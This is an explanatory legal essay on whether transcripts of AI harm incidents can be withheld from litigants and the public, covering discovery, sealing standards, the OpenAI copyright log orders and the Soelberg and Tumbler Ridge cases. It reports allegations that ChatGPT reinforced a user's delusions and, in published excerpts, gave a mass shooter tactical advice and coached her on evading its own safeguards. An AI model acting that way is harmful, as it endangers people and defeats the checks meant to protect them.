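# Should transcripts of AI harm incidents be kept from litigants and the public?

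## What is an incident transcript, and who might get to see it?

An incident transcript is the stored exchange between a user and an AI system that preceded or accompanied a harm. Families, prosecutors and governments now want these transcripts as evidence, mostly in American courts, and the company that runs the system usually has the only complete copy. Police say Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Greenwich, Connecticut, in August 2025. He had spent months talking to OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT. Her estate is suing OpenAI and alleges that the company has declined to hand over the full chat history, as Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’* (2025).

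The law that decides who can see an incident transcript comes mostly from judges' rulings in disputes over newspapers, police files and car parts, and very little of it is about AI.

### What the record contains

A transcript can mislead on its own, because a reply that looks reckless may result from an instruction the user never saw or a detail the system carried over from a chat months earlier. Lawyers therefore have reason to request the whole incident record: the transcript plus metadata, system instructions, safety flags and the company's internal reviews. The company holds all of this, while people outside it have often seen some parts but hardly ever the others.

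| Part | What it is | Who outside the company may have seen it |
|---|---|---|
| User messages | What the person typed, spoke or uploaded | The user, anyone the user showed, sometimes police or outside reviewers |
| Model replies | What the system produced in answer | The same people |
| System instructions | Standing text that the company or an app developer places ahead of the conversation to govern the replies | Usually nobody, unless the company publishes them |
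| Memory | Details from earlier chats that the system reuses in later ones | The user, at least in part |
| Metadata | Times, model version, account and device details | The user sees a little of it |
| Safety-classifier flags | Scores from automated filters that look for signs of violence or self-harm | Usually nobody |
| Account reviews | Staff notes on a flagged account, and decisions to warn, ban or call the police | Police, if the company made a referral |

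Several people may have read the conversation before any family asks for it. Soelberg posted hours of YouTube videos in which he scrolls through his chats. The videos don't show him specifically discussing killing his mother or himself, which is one reason the rest of the chats matter to the estate. Two ChatGPT users allege in a proposed class action that outside companies review millions of conversations without the users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. Prosecutors in Tampa quoted a murder suspect's questions to ChatGPT in charging papers, according to Particle News' *OpenAI faces new scrutiny over missed police alerts*.

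The parts that the fewest people can read may matter most in a lawsuit about what the company knew or chose. The Adams estate alleges that OpenAI instructed ChatGPT not to challenge false premises, and nobody can confirm or refute that from the chat alone. OpenAI has conceded that its classifier sometimes underestimates the severity of a conversation, as Ars Technica reported in *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"*, so a plaintiff will want to know what score a particular conversation received. Account reviews raise the same issue. The Canadian Press reported in *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) that OpenAI banned the shooter's account eight months before the shooter killed eight people in British Columbia in February 2026, and that the shooter then opened another account. The chats would not show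 why OpenAI's staff banned the first account instead of calling the police, but internal notes might. Linking the two accounts to one person requires metadata.

### Five stages, and what can stop a transcript at each

A transcript may no longer exist by the time anyone looks for it. The user may have deleted it or chosen a temporary chat, or the company's ordinary retention schedule may have erased it before anyone connected the death with a chatbot. Once a company can reasonably expect a lawsuit, American law obliges it to preserve relevant evidence, and a judge can specify what that covers. In 2025, in a copyright case brought by the *New York Times* and other publishers, a federal court ordered OpenAI to retain all ChatGPT logs indefinitely, including deleted and temporary chats. OpenAI objected that the order forced it to abandon long-standing privacy norms. Belanger's *NYT to start searching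 deleted ChatGPT logs after beating OpenAI in court* (2025) reports that Judge Sidney Stein immediately rejected the objection and suggested that the company's own user agreement allowed for retention in a legal process. The parties to that commercial dispute were large organisations that already had lawyers, but a bereaved family that first learns of the chats a year later has no such order to rely on.

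The opposing side may see the transcript next, in discovery, the pre-trial stage in which each side must give the other relevant evidence. The company can object that a request covers irrelevant material, that complying would cost too much, that a privilege protects the documents, or that a statute forbids disclosure. For the last objection, AI companies have invoked the Stored Communications Act, which limits when certain communication services may disclose the contents of users' messages. If the two sides cannot agree, a judge decides. Besides ordering or refusing disclosure, the judge can issue a protective order, which limits who may see evidence exchanged in discovery and how they may use it, or can inspect the disputed documents privately, which is called in camera review.

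In the copyright case, OpenAI argued that the request for its logs went too far even with a protective order, and compared it to making Google hand over millions of irrelevant Gmail messages. The newspapers answered that their lawyers and experts had worked under the case's confidentiality terms for two years without giving OpenAI cause for concern, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*. The National Law Review reported that the court ordered OpenAI to produce the logs under the protective order, after de-identification, which means removing names, contact details and other identifiers. De-identification protects privacy much less in a wrongful-death case, because everyone in the courtroom knows whose conversation it is.

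In camera review is limited by the judge's time. In a lawsuit by Kenneth Kamakana, a Honolulu police detective, Magistrate Judge Leslie Kobayashi reviewed hundreds of pages line by line before unsealing most of them. A newspaper's lawyer called her review "exhaustive if not exhausting", according to The Honolulu Advertiser's *Records case now in hands of judges*. A heavy user's chat history could be far longer. In its answer to the lawsuit over the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, OpenAI said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

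That count became public because OpenAI included it in a court filing arguing that a "full reading" of the chat history cleared its product, as Bloomberg Law reported in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). Filing is the third stage, and either side can do it. A document filed with a court for a decision is a judicial record, which the law presumes is open to the public. *Testimony of Dan Levine and Lisa Girion, Reuters News* (2019), given to Congress by two journalists who investigated court secrecy, says such filings are generally the only way, short of a trial, for discovery material to become public. A judge can keep a document out of the public file by sealing it. The parties can also keep material from the public without a ruling, by not filing it. If they file a dozen quoted lines and leave the other thousand pages in their lawyers' offices, those pages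 never become judicial records.

Most of what the parties show a jury at trial becomes public right away. If they settle first, unfiled documents stay with the parties, and sealed documents tend to stay sealed unless someone asks a judge to open them. The parties cannot guarantee this secrecy by contract. When Kamakana settled with the city, both sides agreed that the records would stay sealed, but the appeals court upheld the order opening them because it found no compelling reason for secrecy, as the law firm KMTG explained in a note on the case.

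Release to regulators or the public is logically the last stage, but it can happen earlier. A plaintiff's lawyer who finds evidence of a continuing danger often cannot send it to a safety agency, because protective orders commonly restrict its use to the lawsuit. Levine and Girion describe a decade of rollover lawsuits in which judges kept General Motors' records on roof strength secret, until a Los Angeles judge released them in 2004 to plaintiffs who wanted to share them with regulators. Police and regulators with their own legal powers can go directly to the company, and may have a transcript long before the family does. The public mostly has to wait for a court ruling. On December 3, 2026, for example, a federal judge in California ordered the release of the Tumbler Ridge chats, except for passages on making weapons.

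### Why filing a document changes the rules

The leading authority on unfiled evidence is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Seattle Times Co. v. Rhinehart* (1984). Keith Rhinehart led the Aquarian Foundation, a small religious group in Washington State whose members believed that a medium could communicate with the dead. He sued two newspapers for defamation and invasion of privacy. In discovery, the newspapers demanded the names of the group's donors and made clear that they would keep publishing articles about the group. The trial judge ordered Rhinehart to identify five years of donors and at first refused him a protective order because his fears were too vague. After members of the group described threats, assaults and abusive calls in sworn statements, the judge barred the newspapers from publishing what they learned through discovery or using it for anything except the case.

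All nine justices rejected the newspapers' argument that this violated the First Amendment. The newspapers had the donor list only because a court had compelled Rhinehart to supply it, and a litigant has no constitutional right to information that the rules make available solely for trying a lawsuit. Discovery had never been open to the public at common law. It is also broad, since the rules don't distinguish private information from any other kind, and much of what surfaces has little to do with the claim. The Court reasoned that without some control over how this information is used, people might drop good claims rather than have their private information exposed. It upheld the order because the judge had found good cause, the order covered only pre-trial civil discovery, and the newspapers remained free to publish the same facts if they got them elsewhere.

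The last condition matters a good deal for chat logs because a protective order in the Adams case could bind the estate's lawyers but could not cover the videos that Soelberg posted himself. In the 1984 case, secrecy protected Rhinehart, a plaintiff and private person, from defendants who wanted to publish. In lawsuits over chatbots, the company more often asks for confidentiality, though a family may want it too when the file contains a dead teenager's most intimate messages.

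Good cause is usually enough for a protective order over unfiled evidence. It is the lower of two standards, and the one used in *Rhinehart*. Rule 26(c) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the model for Washington State's rule, lets a judge who finds good cause protect a party or person from "annoyance, embarrassment, oppression, or undue burden or expense". The rule also covers trade secrets.

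Federal courts in the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and eight other western states, apply the higher standard, "compelling reasons," to requests to seal filings that bear on the merits of a case. The judge must identify a specific reason for sealing, support it with facts rather than conjecture, and weigh it against the public's interest in access. A filing can qualify for sealing if it contains business information that would hurt a company's competitive standing, or if someone might use it to spread libel or gratify private spite.

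The two standards differ on embarrassment. Rule 26(c) lists it as a ground for a protective order. In the Ninth Circuit's *Washington v. Wechsler* (2025), an unpublished decision, two people suing Los Angeles police officers asked to seal 40 audio and video exhibits that they feared would embarrass them socially and professionally. The judges held that embarrassment alone was not enough. One clip contained a social security number, and the remedy was to redact the number rather than seal all 40 exhibits.

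A protective order that met the lower standard is not enough to keep a document sealed once it is filed in court. In *Lee v. Hawaii Pacific University et al*, the defendants pointed out that both sides had agreed to a protective order requiring them to file confidential material under seal. The federal court replied that they still had to show compelling reasons for sealing material that supported a dispositive motion, one that could decide the case.

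The standard for sealing a filing depends on the motion it accompanies. The main ruling is the Ninth Circuit's *Center for Auto Safety v. Chrysler Group* (2016). Car owners had obtained documents that Chrysler marked confidential under a protective order. The owners asked the judge to make Chrysler warn others about an allegedly defective part, and both sides attached some of these documents to their filings. The trial judge applied the good cause standard and sealed them, because the motion could not finally decide any part of the case. A consumer group, the Center for Auto Safety, intervened, and the appeals court held, two to one, that the higher standard applies whenever a motion is "more than tangentially related to the merits". It sent the case back for a new decision on the documents. Judge Sandra Ikuta dissented, arguing that Chrysler had been entitled to rely on the protective order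 when it handed over the documents.

Ikuta had a point that a company that distrusts protective orders will fight harder over producing documents. The objection seems weaker for incident transcripts. In a lawsuit over what a chatbot told someone before a death, the conversation is the substance of the case, and any defendant should expect to see it attached to an important motion. The lower standard could still cover a transcript attached to a side dispute about discovery.

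All this describes federal courts in one region. State courts have their own sealing rules, and lawsuits over the Greenwich deaths are under way in both systems. *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (Daily Journal, 2026) reports that Adams's estate is suing in a California state court and her son's estate in a federal one. The two judges could therefore disagree about whether to seal the same messages.

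### Shielded from whom?

Whether to shield transcripts from discovery is therefore a separate question from whether to shield them from the public. Under a protective order, a plaintiff's lawyer can read an entire incident record while reporters, researchers and other users of the product see none of it. This is normal in American litigation until someone files the material in court. The Florida Senate's *Review of the Sunshine in Litigation Act* (2011) uses a scholar's terms to distinguish "judicial information", which is tied directly to a court's decisions, from "litigant-centered information", such as unfiled discovery and private settlements, which the court process generates but no judge relies on.

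Secrecy can also harm different people depending on who is denied the transcript. If the company withholds it from the plaintiff, the claim may fail for lack of proof, whatever its merit. If only the public is denied it, the claim can go ahead, and any harm falls on other users of the product, who might have learned something from the transcript. The arguments for withholding change as well. A user's privacy is a fairly weak reason to deny evidence to a court that can restrict who reads it, but a much stronger reason to keep the transcript off the internet. Someone could consistently favour very broad discovery and very cautious publication.

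Regulators and researchers don't fit neatly under either "litigants" or "the public." They are not parties to the lawsuit, so they can't get the records through discovery, and they could do their work without the records being published.

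## Must AI companies give conversation logs to the people suing them?

In American federal courts, AI companies usually must hand over conversation logs if the logs are relevant to the case and producing them is proportional to its needs. Both conditions come from Rule 26(b)(1) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which allows discovery of "any nonprivileged matter that is relevant to any party's claim or defense". The side that asks a judge to compel production must first show that both are met, as the Southern District of New York explained in *Authors Guild v. OpenAI Inc* (2025), a ruling in the copyright litigation against OpenAI.

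Relevance is easy to show. A document can be relevant without proving anything by itself, and evidence for a defence counts as much as evidence for a claim. Companies therefore mostly argue about proportionality. The rule lists what a judge should weigh: the importance of the issues, the money at stake, which side has access to the information, what each side can afford, how much the evidence would help resolve the dispute, and whether the burden of producing it outweighs the likely benefit. Judges also treat privacy as one of the burdens, though the rule doesn't list it.

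The copyright litigation against OpenAI is the fullest test so far of how courts handle demands for chatbot logs. The newspapers and authors suing the company want to know how often ChatGPT reproduced their work for users, and the evidence is in the conversations of people who have nothing to do with the lawsuit. A family that wants one dead person's chats is making a quite different request, but the New York judges have now heard most of the objections a company could raise against it.

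### Saving the logs

The first fight was over deletion. In January 2025 the newspapers asked Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles the pre-trial disputes, to make OpenAI keep all its output logs, which record users' prompts and ChatGPT's replies. Wang refused to order OpenAI to keep them all, but she asked whether it could set aside or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete. She wanted to hear "why you can't, as opposed to why you would not". OpenAI cited its users' wishes and privacy laws around the world that provide for deletion.

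Four months later, the company still hadn't said whether it would save those chats without a court order. On May 13, Wang's *Order* (2025) required the company to start saving all the data it would otherwise delete, and to store that data separately, even if a user requested the deletion or a privacy law required it.

OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider. Three days after the first order, in *In re Open AI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig* (2025), she observed that nobody disputed the relevance of the logs as a whole. She took OpenAI to be arguing that the deleted chats were much like the retained ones, so losing them would not distort a sample. In June, Judge Stein, the district judge in charge of the litigation, did not accept that argument. He called it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright, according to Bloomberg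 Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025).

The inference seems weak for copyright, since someone who asks a chatbot for a paywalled article probably doesn't see the request as something to hide. It is much stronger for violence or self-harm, where the user may have had strong reasons to delete the conversation that a court most needs. In October 2025 Wang lifted the duty to save newly deleted chats, so the order gives no general protection to evidence in later injury cases.

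### From 1.4 billion conversations to 20 million

OpenAI holds tens of billions of conversations. Once it compresses the older ones, it can search them only by a little metadata, such as the date. The company said it would have to decompress all of them to find every chat that mentions the *New York Times*. The two sides therefore agreed to use a sample, but they disagreed about its size. In May 2025 the newspapers proposed more than 1.4 billion conversations, and in June OpenAI offered 20 million. In July the newspapers asked Wang to order 120 million, but they eventually accepted the 20 million while keeping the right to ask for more, according to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

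These numbers are so large because the newspapers were looking for something rare. They and their expert estimated that between 0.001% and 0.006% of conversations would contain it, or roughly 200 to 1,200 in a sample of 20 million. A sample of 100,000 might easily have contained only one or two.

In October 2025 the parties disagreed about what the agreement meant. The newspapers believed that OpenAI had promised them the whole sample, stripped of identifiers. OpenAI said it had promised only to build a sample that both sides could search for relevant chats, and that it would hand over what the searches found. Wang sided with the newspapers in a November 7 order and refused on December 3 to reconsider it. She also ordered OpenAI to give the same logs to the authors suing it in a parallel class action.

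Her first order was brief and relied partly on *Concord v. Anthropic*, a suit by music publishers in which a federal court in California had required Anthropic in May 2025 to produce an entire sample of 5 million records. OpenAI answered that Anthropic had volunteered to produce the entire sample once the parties had negotiated it, so the California court never had to weigh users' privacy in deciding whether to compel production. If that account is right, *Concord* is weak authority for forcing a company to hand over its logs. It shows that one AI company was willing to give an opponent millions of prompts and replies, but a judge who compels a company to do so needs other reasons, and Wang gave some in December.

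### The case for withholding the sample

OpenAI (2025) made its fullest argument in a brief to Stein on December 10. It first argued that the people whose chats were in the sample had "no role or stake" in the lawsuit and no opportunity to object, although the sample was bound to include their finances, their immigration problems, letters to their partners and perhaps some legally privileged material. The company called the order one of the largest transfers of private information that a federal district court had ever required. It also quoted an earlier appeals court decision that made the trial judge responsible for protecting people outside a lawsuit, because they are usually not in court to protect themselves.

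OpenAI argued that de-identification did not solve this. Two sworn declarations from its witnesses explained that the process was not designed to remove private information that doesn't identify anyone, like a medical history or a company's source code, and the newspapers had not rebutted them. The brief added that people have sometimes traced de-identified records back to individuals.

OpenAI also accused the court of a double standard. Wang had denied its request for the *Times*'s own logs from ChatExplorer, a tool that runs on OpenAI's models. The *Times* had resisted that request by invoking the reporter's privilege, which protects journalists' confidential material. According to OpenAI's brief, neither of Wang's rulings on the 20 million logs explained why other people's private details could be inspected when those typed by *Times* staff could not.

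The difference is partly legal, since journalists have a recognised privilege to assert and ordinary chatbot users do not. But this doesn't fully explain it, because a random sample of 20 million chats presumably includes chats by other journalists and by lawyers, and nobody was in court to assert a privilege for them.

Finally, OpenAI argued that it had offered a practical alternative. It would find the relevant chats with search terms and n-gram matching, which looks for runs of words that also appear in a newspaper's articles, and produce them under confidentiality rules. For everything else, the parties could use classifiers, which automatically label what people use ChatGPT for without anyone reading the messages. OpenAI said that Wang never acknowledged this proposal. In an earlier objection, filed on November 24, OpenAI (2025) had pointed out that the newspapers' written requests asked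 only for logs "related to" their content, so the court had given them far more than they requested. And in *Nichols v. Noom*, a 2021 case about a weight-loss app, another judge in the same district had rejected an unfiltered production of users' chats and ordered the parties to use search terms.

In a November 12 letter, the newspapers called the concern for users a "pretext" for not producing evidence (News Plaintiffs, 2025).

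### How the judges answered

Wang accepted that the users' privacy interests were "sincere", but she thought three safeguards protected them adequately: the parties had already cut the logs from tens of billions to 20 million, OpenAI was removing identifiers, and a protective order restricted what the plaintiffs could do with the material. The chats that had nothing to do with newspapers were relevant because of OpenAI's own defence. The company says its use of the articles is fair use, partly because people overwhelmingly use ChatGPT for other things, and the unrelated chats are evidence of that. She distinguished *Noom* on the same ground, because the unrelated chats in that case had no bearing on the dispute.

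Stein affirmed her orders on January 5, 2026. OpenAI had relied most heavily on *SEC v. Rajaratnam*, a 2010 decision by the federal appeals court that covers New York. The Securities and Exchange Commission, suing over insider trading, wanted thousands of phone calls that the government had wiretapped for a criminal case. The trial judge ordered the defendants to hand them over, but the appeals court reversed because the judge had not properly balanced the agency's need against the privacy of hundreds of innocent people on the calls and had not limited the disclosure to relevant conversations. The court added that a protective order was not enough because it could not prevent the initial disclosure to the other side.

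Stein distinguished the wiretap case, which on its face fits OpenAI's situation rather well, by how the conversations were obtained. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) summarises his reasoning. The wiretaps were secret recordings and possibly illegal, while ChatGPT users gave their words to OpenAI voluntarily and nobody questioned its right to keep them, so he considered the users' privacy interest weaker. He also found no case that required a judge to order the least burdensome discovery possible, or to explain why she had rejected a party's alternative.

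The distinction seems sound as far as the wiretaps go, but it overlooks that a person can willingly give a company a secret and still mind a great deal when the company's opponents read it. Stein's point about alternatives is stronger than OpenAI's brief suggests. The company cited a passage of Rule 26 that tells judges to limit discovery when a party can get the same thing "from some other source" in a less burdensome way. But OpenAI's searches would have drawn on the same source, with OpenAI choosing what came out. Data Privacy and Security Insider makes the related point that when one side controls the search tool and the matching rules, the other side can't check that the results are complete.

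OpenAI's argument about de-identification got the least satisfying reply. If removing names leaves the private content in place, users are protected mostly by the protective order, which depends on the lawyers and experts who read the chats obeying it. Courts rely on that every day, and it may well be enough, but it is a different kind of protection from anonymity.

The January ruling may not predict how other judges will decide. A district judge may overturn a magistrate judge's order of this kind only if it is "clearly erroneous" or "contrary to law", so Stein had to decide whether Wang's choice was permissible, not whether he would have made the same one. Another judge could accept OpenAI's search proposal in a similar case without contradicting him, and trial-level rulings don't bind other courts.

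### 88 million more, and a fight over deletion

On March 9, 2026, Wang widened the production. She ordered OpenAI to produce "the reservoirs of 78 million and 10 million logs" and to work out with the plaintiffs how to de-identify them (quoted in the litigation tracker ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026). These chats date from before OpenAI installed a filter to stop ChatGPT from repeating protected books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026), so they were more likely than later ones to show copying. Whitford and Rubenfeld (2026), in *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases*, reported that the parties were to discuss privacy guardrails in a confidential settlement conference that Friday.

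Wang also found that OpenAI's designated witness, Vincent Monaco, had not prepared properly for his deposition, and ordered him to testify again. That second deposition, in April, led the newspapers to move for sanctions on July 9. Their motion (News Plaintiffs, 2026) is an adversary's account with many passages blacked out, but it describes in unusual detail what can go wrong between a court ordering a company to hand over logs and the other side being able to read them.

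It alleges that OpenAI told the court for two years that it could not search its logs for the newspapers' articles, when it already had tools to do so. It also says that OpenAI had assembled the 78 million conversations, already de-identified, by June 2023, before the first newspaper sued. In February 2026 OpenAI was still objecting that producing them would be a massive burden. In May it said the conversations had been available for inspection since April 2025, among the training data it had opened to the plaintiffs' experts. The newspapers find that hard to reconcile with OpenAI's months of warnings about user privacy, and most people would too.

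The allegations about deletion bear most directly on injury cases. After the *Times* sued in December 2023, the motion says, OpenAI destroyed billions of consumer chats that users had deleted or chosen not to save, along with virtually all the logs from its API, which other companies' software uses to access its models. It also compressed tens of billions of other chats. That complaint seems much weaker to me, since OpenAI later decompressed 20 million of them for the sample. The deletions allegedly continued after Wang's order of May 2025. By the time OpenAI produced the sample, more than a million of the conversations that the newspapers had picked were gone, and it had substituted others. It replaced another 731,402 because of what it called a processing error.

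OpenAI produced the sample on December 15, 2025, after an AI tool had redacted more than 19 billion items from it. At a hearing, Wang calculated that this was over a thousand redactions per log and called the data "unusable". A more legible version followed on January 22, a week before fact discovery ended. OpenAI had described the redactions as "intentionally robust". They could have come from real concern for users or from a wish to use up the time left for discovery.

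The newspapers asked the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample, find that the logs would have shown substantial copying, tell the jury about that finding, and make OpenAI pay their fees. A lawyer for the *Daily News* said, "This motion asks the court to punish OpenAI for hiding and destroying evidence" (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*).

OpenAI opposed the motion in August. It accused the newspapers of trying to "rewrite history" and of seeking an "end run around proving their case", and said it had spent hundreds of hours and millions of dollars on discovery (MLex, *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’*, 2026). It also argued that the newspapers had based their complaint on routine practices in heavily litigated cases (Mealey's, *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion*,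 2026). By early November, the publishers were waiting for a ruling on summary judgment, a decision on the merits without a trial (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

### One person's conversations

In a wrongful-death case, Suzanne Adams's estate is asking for much less, only the chats of her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg. Soelberg's own estate is suing OpenAI in federal court, and the company has not managed to halt that case. The judge in either case could be the first to rule on the logs.

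Almost none of what made OpenAI's privacy argument strong in New York applies here. The chats come from one user rather than millions of strangers. He is dead, and the people legally responsible for his affairs are themselves suing the company. If OpenAI invokes the Stored Communications Act, the Act allows disclosure with the user's consent, which an executor may be able to give for him. *Rajaratnam* would not help OpenAI much either, since the appeals court was concerned about hundreds of innocent people whose calls had nothing to do with the case. Soelberg's chats will still include some innocent people, because users talk to chatbots about their relatives and neighbours, but a protective order can fairly easily keep a few names confidential.

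The logs' relevance is also much clearer in the Adams case than in the newspapers' case, where the newspapers had to explain why 99.99% of their sample mattered at all. The Adams estate alleges that months of conversation fed a man's delusions about his mother, so a dull exchange from March could matter as much as an alarming one from August. It might show when the replies began to change, or that they never did. A search for words like "kill" would miss most of this evidence.

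OpenAI has itself argued that context matters. Its answer in the Raine case relied on a "full reading" of Adam Raine's chats and a count of the times ChatGPT had directed him to seek help, so the company can evidently find and review one user's history. Having used a full reading in its own defence, it would also have trouble persuading a judge that a family's request for the full chats is excessive.

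The other factors in Rule 26 mostly favor production too. A death is among the most important issues in civil litigation. The company has the logs, and the family has only what the user saved or posted. Retrieving one account's logs costs very little compared with retrieving 20 million, even if the user talked to ChatGPT every day for a year. I find it hard to make a proportionality argument against giving the lawyers the complete transcript in a case like this, as long as a protective order is in place.

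Harder requests will follow, because lawyers in product cases often ask for records of similar incidents to show that the manufacturer knew of a danger. A family's lawyer could reasonably want other users' chats in which ChatGPT went along with a delusion or discussed suicide. That would again expose the chats of people outside the case, and these chats would be far more sensitive than a random sample because the lawyers would be selecting them for distress. Wang's approach of allowing a limited number of logs, without identifiers and under a protective order, is a starting point. But OpenAI's proposal to use classifiers looks better here than it did in the copyright case. A count of the conversations the company's own filters flagged, with an account of what it did about them, might prove that it knew of the danger without anyone reading thousands of strangers' chats.

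A family's more immediate problem is that chats may be deleted before it can ask for them. OpenAI told the court in May 2026 that it keeps even material designated for deletion for 30 days. If Soelberg had deleted a chat on the day he died, his relatives might have had about a month to learn that it existed and demand that the company save it. The company must preserve evidence once it has reason to expect a lawsuit, even if the family hasn't sent a demand. News reports connecting a killing to ChatGPT ought to give it that reason, but a suicide that nobody connects with a chatbot until months later probably doesn't.

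If the log is gone by then, the person suing has limited remedies under American law. Under Rule 37(e), if a judge finds that the loss harmed the other side, the judge may order measures no greater than necessary to cure the harm. The judge may also tell jurors to presume that the missing material was unfavourable to the company, but only if the company meant to deprive its opponent of it. Routine deletion after 30 days will rarely meet that test. A company that still has the log and defies an order to produce it is in a worse position, because the judge can treat the disputed facts as proved.

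### The European rule

Most European courts have nothing like American discovery, so people injured by a product have often had to prove a defect without seeing the manufacturer's files. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, changes this, and it now expressly counts software as a product. It covers death, physical injury and medically recognised harm to psychological health.

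Under Article 9, once a claimant has presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, the court must be able to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal. Disclosure is limited to what is necessary and proportionate. In deciding that, the court considers the interests of everyone concerned, including third parties, and particularly their confidential information and trade secrets. The court can still order the defendant to disclose a trade secret and take specific measures to keep it confidential during and after the proceedings, much as an American judge does with a protective order.

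Under Article 10, if the defendant fails to disclose evidence that the court has ordered it to disclose, the court presumes that the product was defective. The claimant does not have to show that the company acted in bad faith, or spend two years litigating what its engineers could search. The company can still rebut the presumption, and the claimant must still prove the harm and that the defect caused it, though the directive also eases the proof of causation in some cases. Causation may be the hardest part to prove in a chatbot case.

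For a family in Adams's position, this would be better in some ways and worse in others. They would need a plausible case before seeing the logs, whereas an American plaintiff can start requesting them once the lawsuit survives its early stages. Soelberg's videos would probably give his mother's estate a plausible case, but a family with only a phone it can't unlock might not have one. The duty also covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal, so a company that had already deleted the chat could argue that it had nothing to disclose. This might reward companies for keeping less.

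Member states have until December 9, 2026 to write these rules into national law, and the rules apply only to products placed on the market after that date. Deaths connected with older systems are still covered by the 1985 directive, which has no disclosure rule.

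## When can transcripts filed in court be kept from the public?

In a federal court in California, a company can keep a filed transcript from the public only if it gives the judge a specific and compelling reason, and the judge will usually seal only the passages covered by that reason. On December 3, 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused OpenAI's request to seal the Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations with ChatGPT because the company had given no such reason. California's state courts have a similar rule with some larger gaps.

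### Who had already seen the Tumbler Ridge chats

In February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and younger brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. Survivors, witnesses, victims' families and the province of British Columbia are suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in California. OpenAI mainly argues that it had no legal duty to tell the police about Van Rootselaar's chats. It denies having the special duty that a psychotherapist has when a patient threatens an identifiable person, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026).

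By the time Corley ruled, access to the chats had depended largely on luck. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) said in September that every company it had asked for information had complied, according to The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026). But *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reported that the company had refused to give the chat history to the provincial government, according to Niki Sharma, then the province's attorney general. British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce documents for an investigation, and the company asked a court in the province to review the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

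On September 24 the magazine *Mother Jones* published what it described as excerpts, without disclosing its sources. In them ChatGPT gave Van Rootselaar tactical advice about mass killings and coached her on getting around its own safeguards. The office of Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he "was not previously aware of the specific conversations". By the next day, the quotations had prompted Sharma to write to the federal government asking for changes to the Criminal Code. The public had already known for months that OpenAI had banned one of the shooter's accounts without calling the police.

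### OpenAI's three reasons for sealing

The plaintiffs wanted to file amended complaints and briefs that quoted the chats. The briefs opposed OpenAI's motions on *forum non conveniens*, a doctrine that lets a court dismiss a case because another country's courts are a better place to hear it. British Columbia and the public bodies suing with it had also attached the complete chat logs to their complaint as Exhibit 1, so by December the province had the record that OpenAI had refused to give it in September.

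Corley applied the "compelling reasons" standard, found that OpenAI and Altman had not "met their burden", and refused to seal the complaints or the forum briefs. Using that standard for the complaints was hardly controversial under *Center for Auto Safety*, since a complaint sets out the plaintiffs' entire case on the merits. The forum briefs were a closer call, because the question of which country should hear a lawsuit is not about who was at fault.

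OpenAI's first reason for sealing was the RCMP's continuing investigation. An investigation can justify secrecy, since publishing evidence may warn a suspect or influence what witnesses remember. But the police are the ones who know whether that danger exists, and Corley noted that neither the RCMP nor any government body in British Columbia had asked for sealing. The province opposed it. The shooter was dead, and by the autumn politicians were discussing OpenAI itself as the suspect. David Eby, the province's premier, had said that criminal charges should follow if the *Mother Jones* report was accurate. Because OpenAI could face charges, it was poorly placed to judge what the police needed to keep secret.

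The second reason was British Columbia's privacy law. The Canadian Press reported that Corley dismissed this as a "vague reference" to rules on how online platforms use people's information. Such a law restricts what a company may do with its users' data, and OpenAI needed to explain why it should also restrict what an American court puts in its public file. Corley added that the motions had been pending for more than a month and that nobody in British Columbia had asserted a privacy interest.

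A month of silence is weak evidence that nobody minds. Van Rootselaar killed two of the people most likely to have spoken for her privacy, and any surviving relatives might not have known about a sealing motion in San Francisco or might have wanted to stay out of the news. The province's opposition to sealing gave Corley better grounds, although the province is also a plaintiff and has an interest in winning the case.

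If OpenAI wins its forum motions and the lawsuits move to Canada, a Canadian judge could conceivably seal more than Corley did, but a request to seal everything would probably fail there too. In *Sherman Estate v. Donovan* (2021), the Supreme Court of Canada refused to seal the probate files of a murdered Toronto couple. It held that a person who wants secrecy must show a serious risk to an important public interest, and that privacy qualifies only where disclosure would threaten someone's dignity by exposing the most sensitive facts about them. Financial details about an inheritance did not meet that test, but a troubled teenager's months of private conversation might come closer.

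OpenAI's third reason was that the Stored Communications Act limits the disclosure of users' messages. Corley found that OpenAI had shown neither that the Act applies to ChatGPT nor that OpenAI was unable to consent to the disclosure itself. The Act lets the recipient of a message consent to its release, and OpenAI is arguably the recipient of whatever a user types into ChatGPT.

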